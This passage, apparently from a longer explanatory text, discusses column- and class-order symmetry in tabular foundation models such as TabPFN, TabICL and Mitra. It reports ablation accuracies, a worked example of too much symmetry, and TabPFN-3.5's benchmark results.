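Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the effect of these departures on 49 classification tables. Reordering the columns changed the accuracy of the released models by up to 8 percentage points. When they set TabPFN's column-labelling weights to zero, the order of the pairs no longer affected its predictions, and average accuracy did not change. The model had evidently learned to make almost no use of the labels.

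The cleanest ablation is to train a model from scratch with and without the symmetry. Biloš and colleagues did this with TabICL, a similar model that condenses each row into a single vector before it combines rows. They switched off its column position codes, replaced its output layer with one that treats all classes alike, or did both.

| Version of TabICL | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% |
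| No column positions | 82.1% |
| All classes treated alike | 82.6% |
| Both changes | 80.3% |

The correct symmetry did not raise accuracy, and the two changes together lowered it by 2.6 points, partly because this version of TabICL can have too much symmetry. Reordering the columns of the entire table leaves the task unchanged, but reordering the values within one row changes it. If all columns have the same distribution of values, a model without column positions that condenses each row before it receives any labels cannot distinguish these two operations.

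Suppose a table has three yes-or-no columns, all eight combinations are equally common, and the label equals the first column. A model that can use only the number of yeses in a row gets at most six of the eight combinations right, or 75%. When Biloš and colleagues removed column positions from the released first version of TabICL, its accuracy fell 44 points on *balance-scale*, a real four-column table of this kind.

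A third model, Mitra, has no column positions and treats all columns identically. Its accuracy across the 49 tables was 86.0%, compared with 85.4% for TabPFN and 86.4% for the second version of TabICL, and it had no trouble with *balance-scale*. Biloš and colleagues suggest that this is because Mitra's cells have access to the training labels from the first layer and are never condensed into one vector per row. In the three-column example, the first column can then be distinguished because it agrees with the labels. Exact column symmetry is therefore compatible with high accuracy, though these tests do not show that it improves accuracy. Its clear benefit is that predictions no longer depend on an arbitrary column order.

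The order of the classes raises the same problem. *EquiTabPFN* (2025) demonstrates it with nine training points on a grid, each in its own class. Listing the classes in three different orders led the first TabPFN to produce three visibly different maps of predictions. Biloš and colleagues removed the dependence on class order by having each model make one yes-or-no prediction per class. This did not reduce accuracy, but it requires one run per class.

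Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents the newest version of the model at the time of writing, which still doesn't have exact column symmetry. It builds each unit of its input from three columns at fixed distances from each other, wraps round at the end of the table, and uses the same weights everywhere. This has the form of a circular convolution across columns with gaps in the filter. The model doesn't rely on neighbouring columns being related, since the attention layers that follow can combine any columns. To reduce the dependence on order, it averages the predictions of eight runs, each on a different permutation of the table.

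TabPFN-3.5 handles up to a million rows and ranked first of 89 entries on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. The top ten were all tabular foundation models or automated systems that tune and combine many models. Prior Labs reports that on BeyondArena, which includes harder cases, tuned combinations of fully connected networks still did best on large tables. They also led on tables where the test rows come from a later period or from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on those tables when the comparison excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows. With more than 100,000 rows, a fully connected network can learn the role of every column from the table itself.
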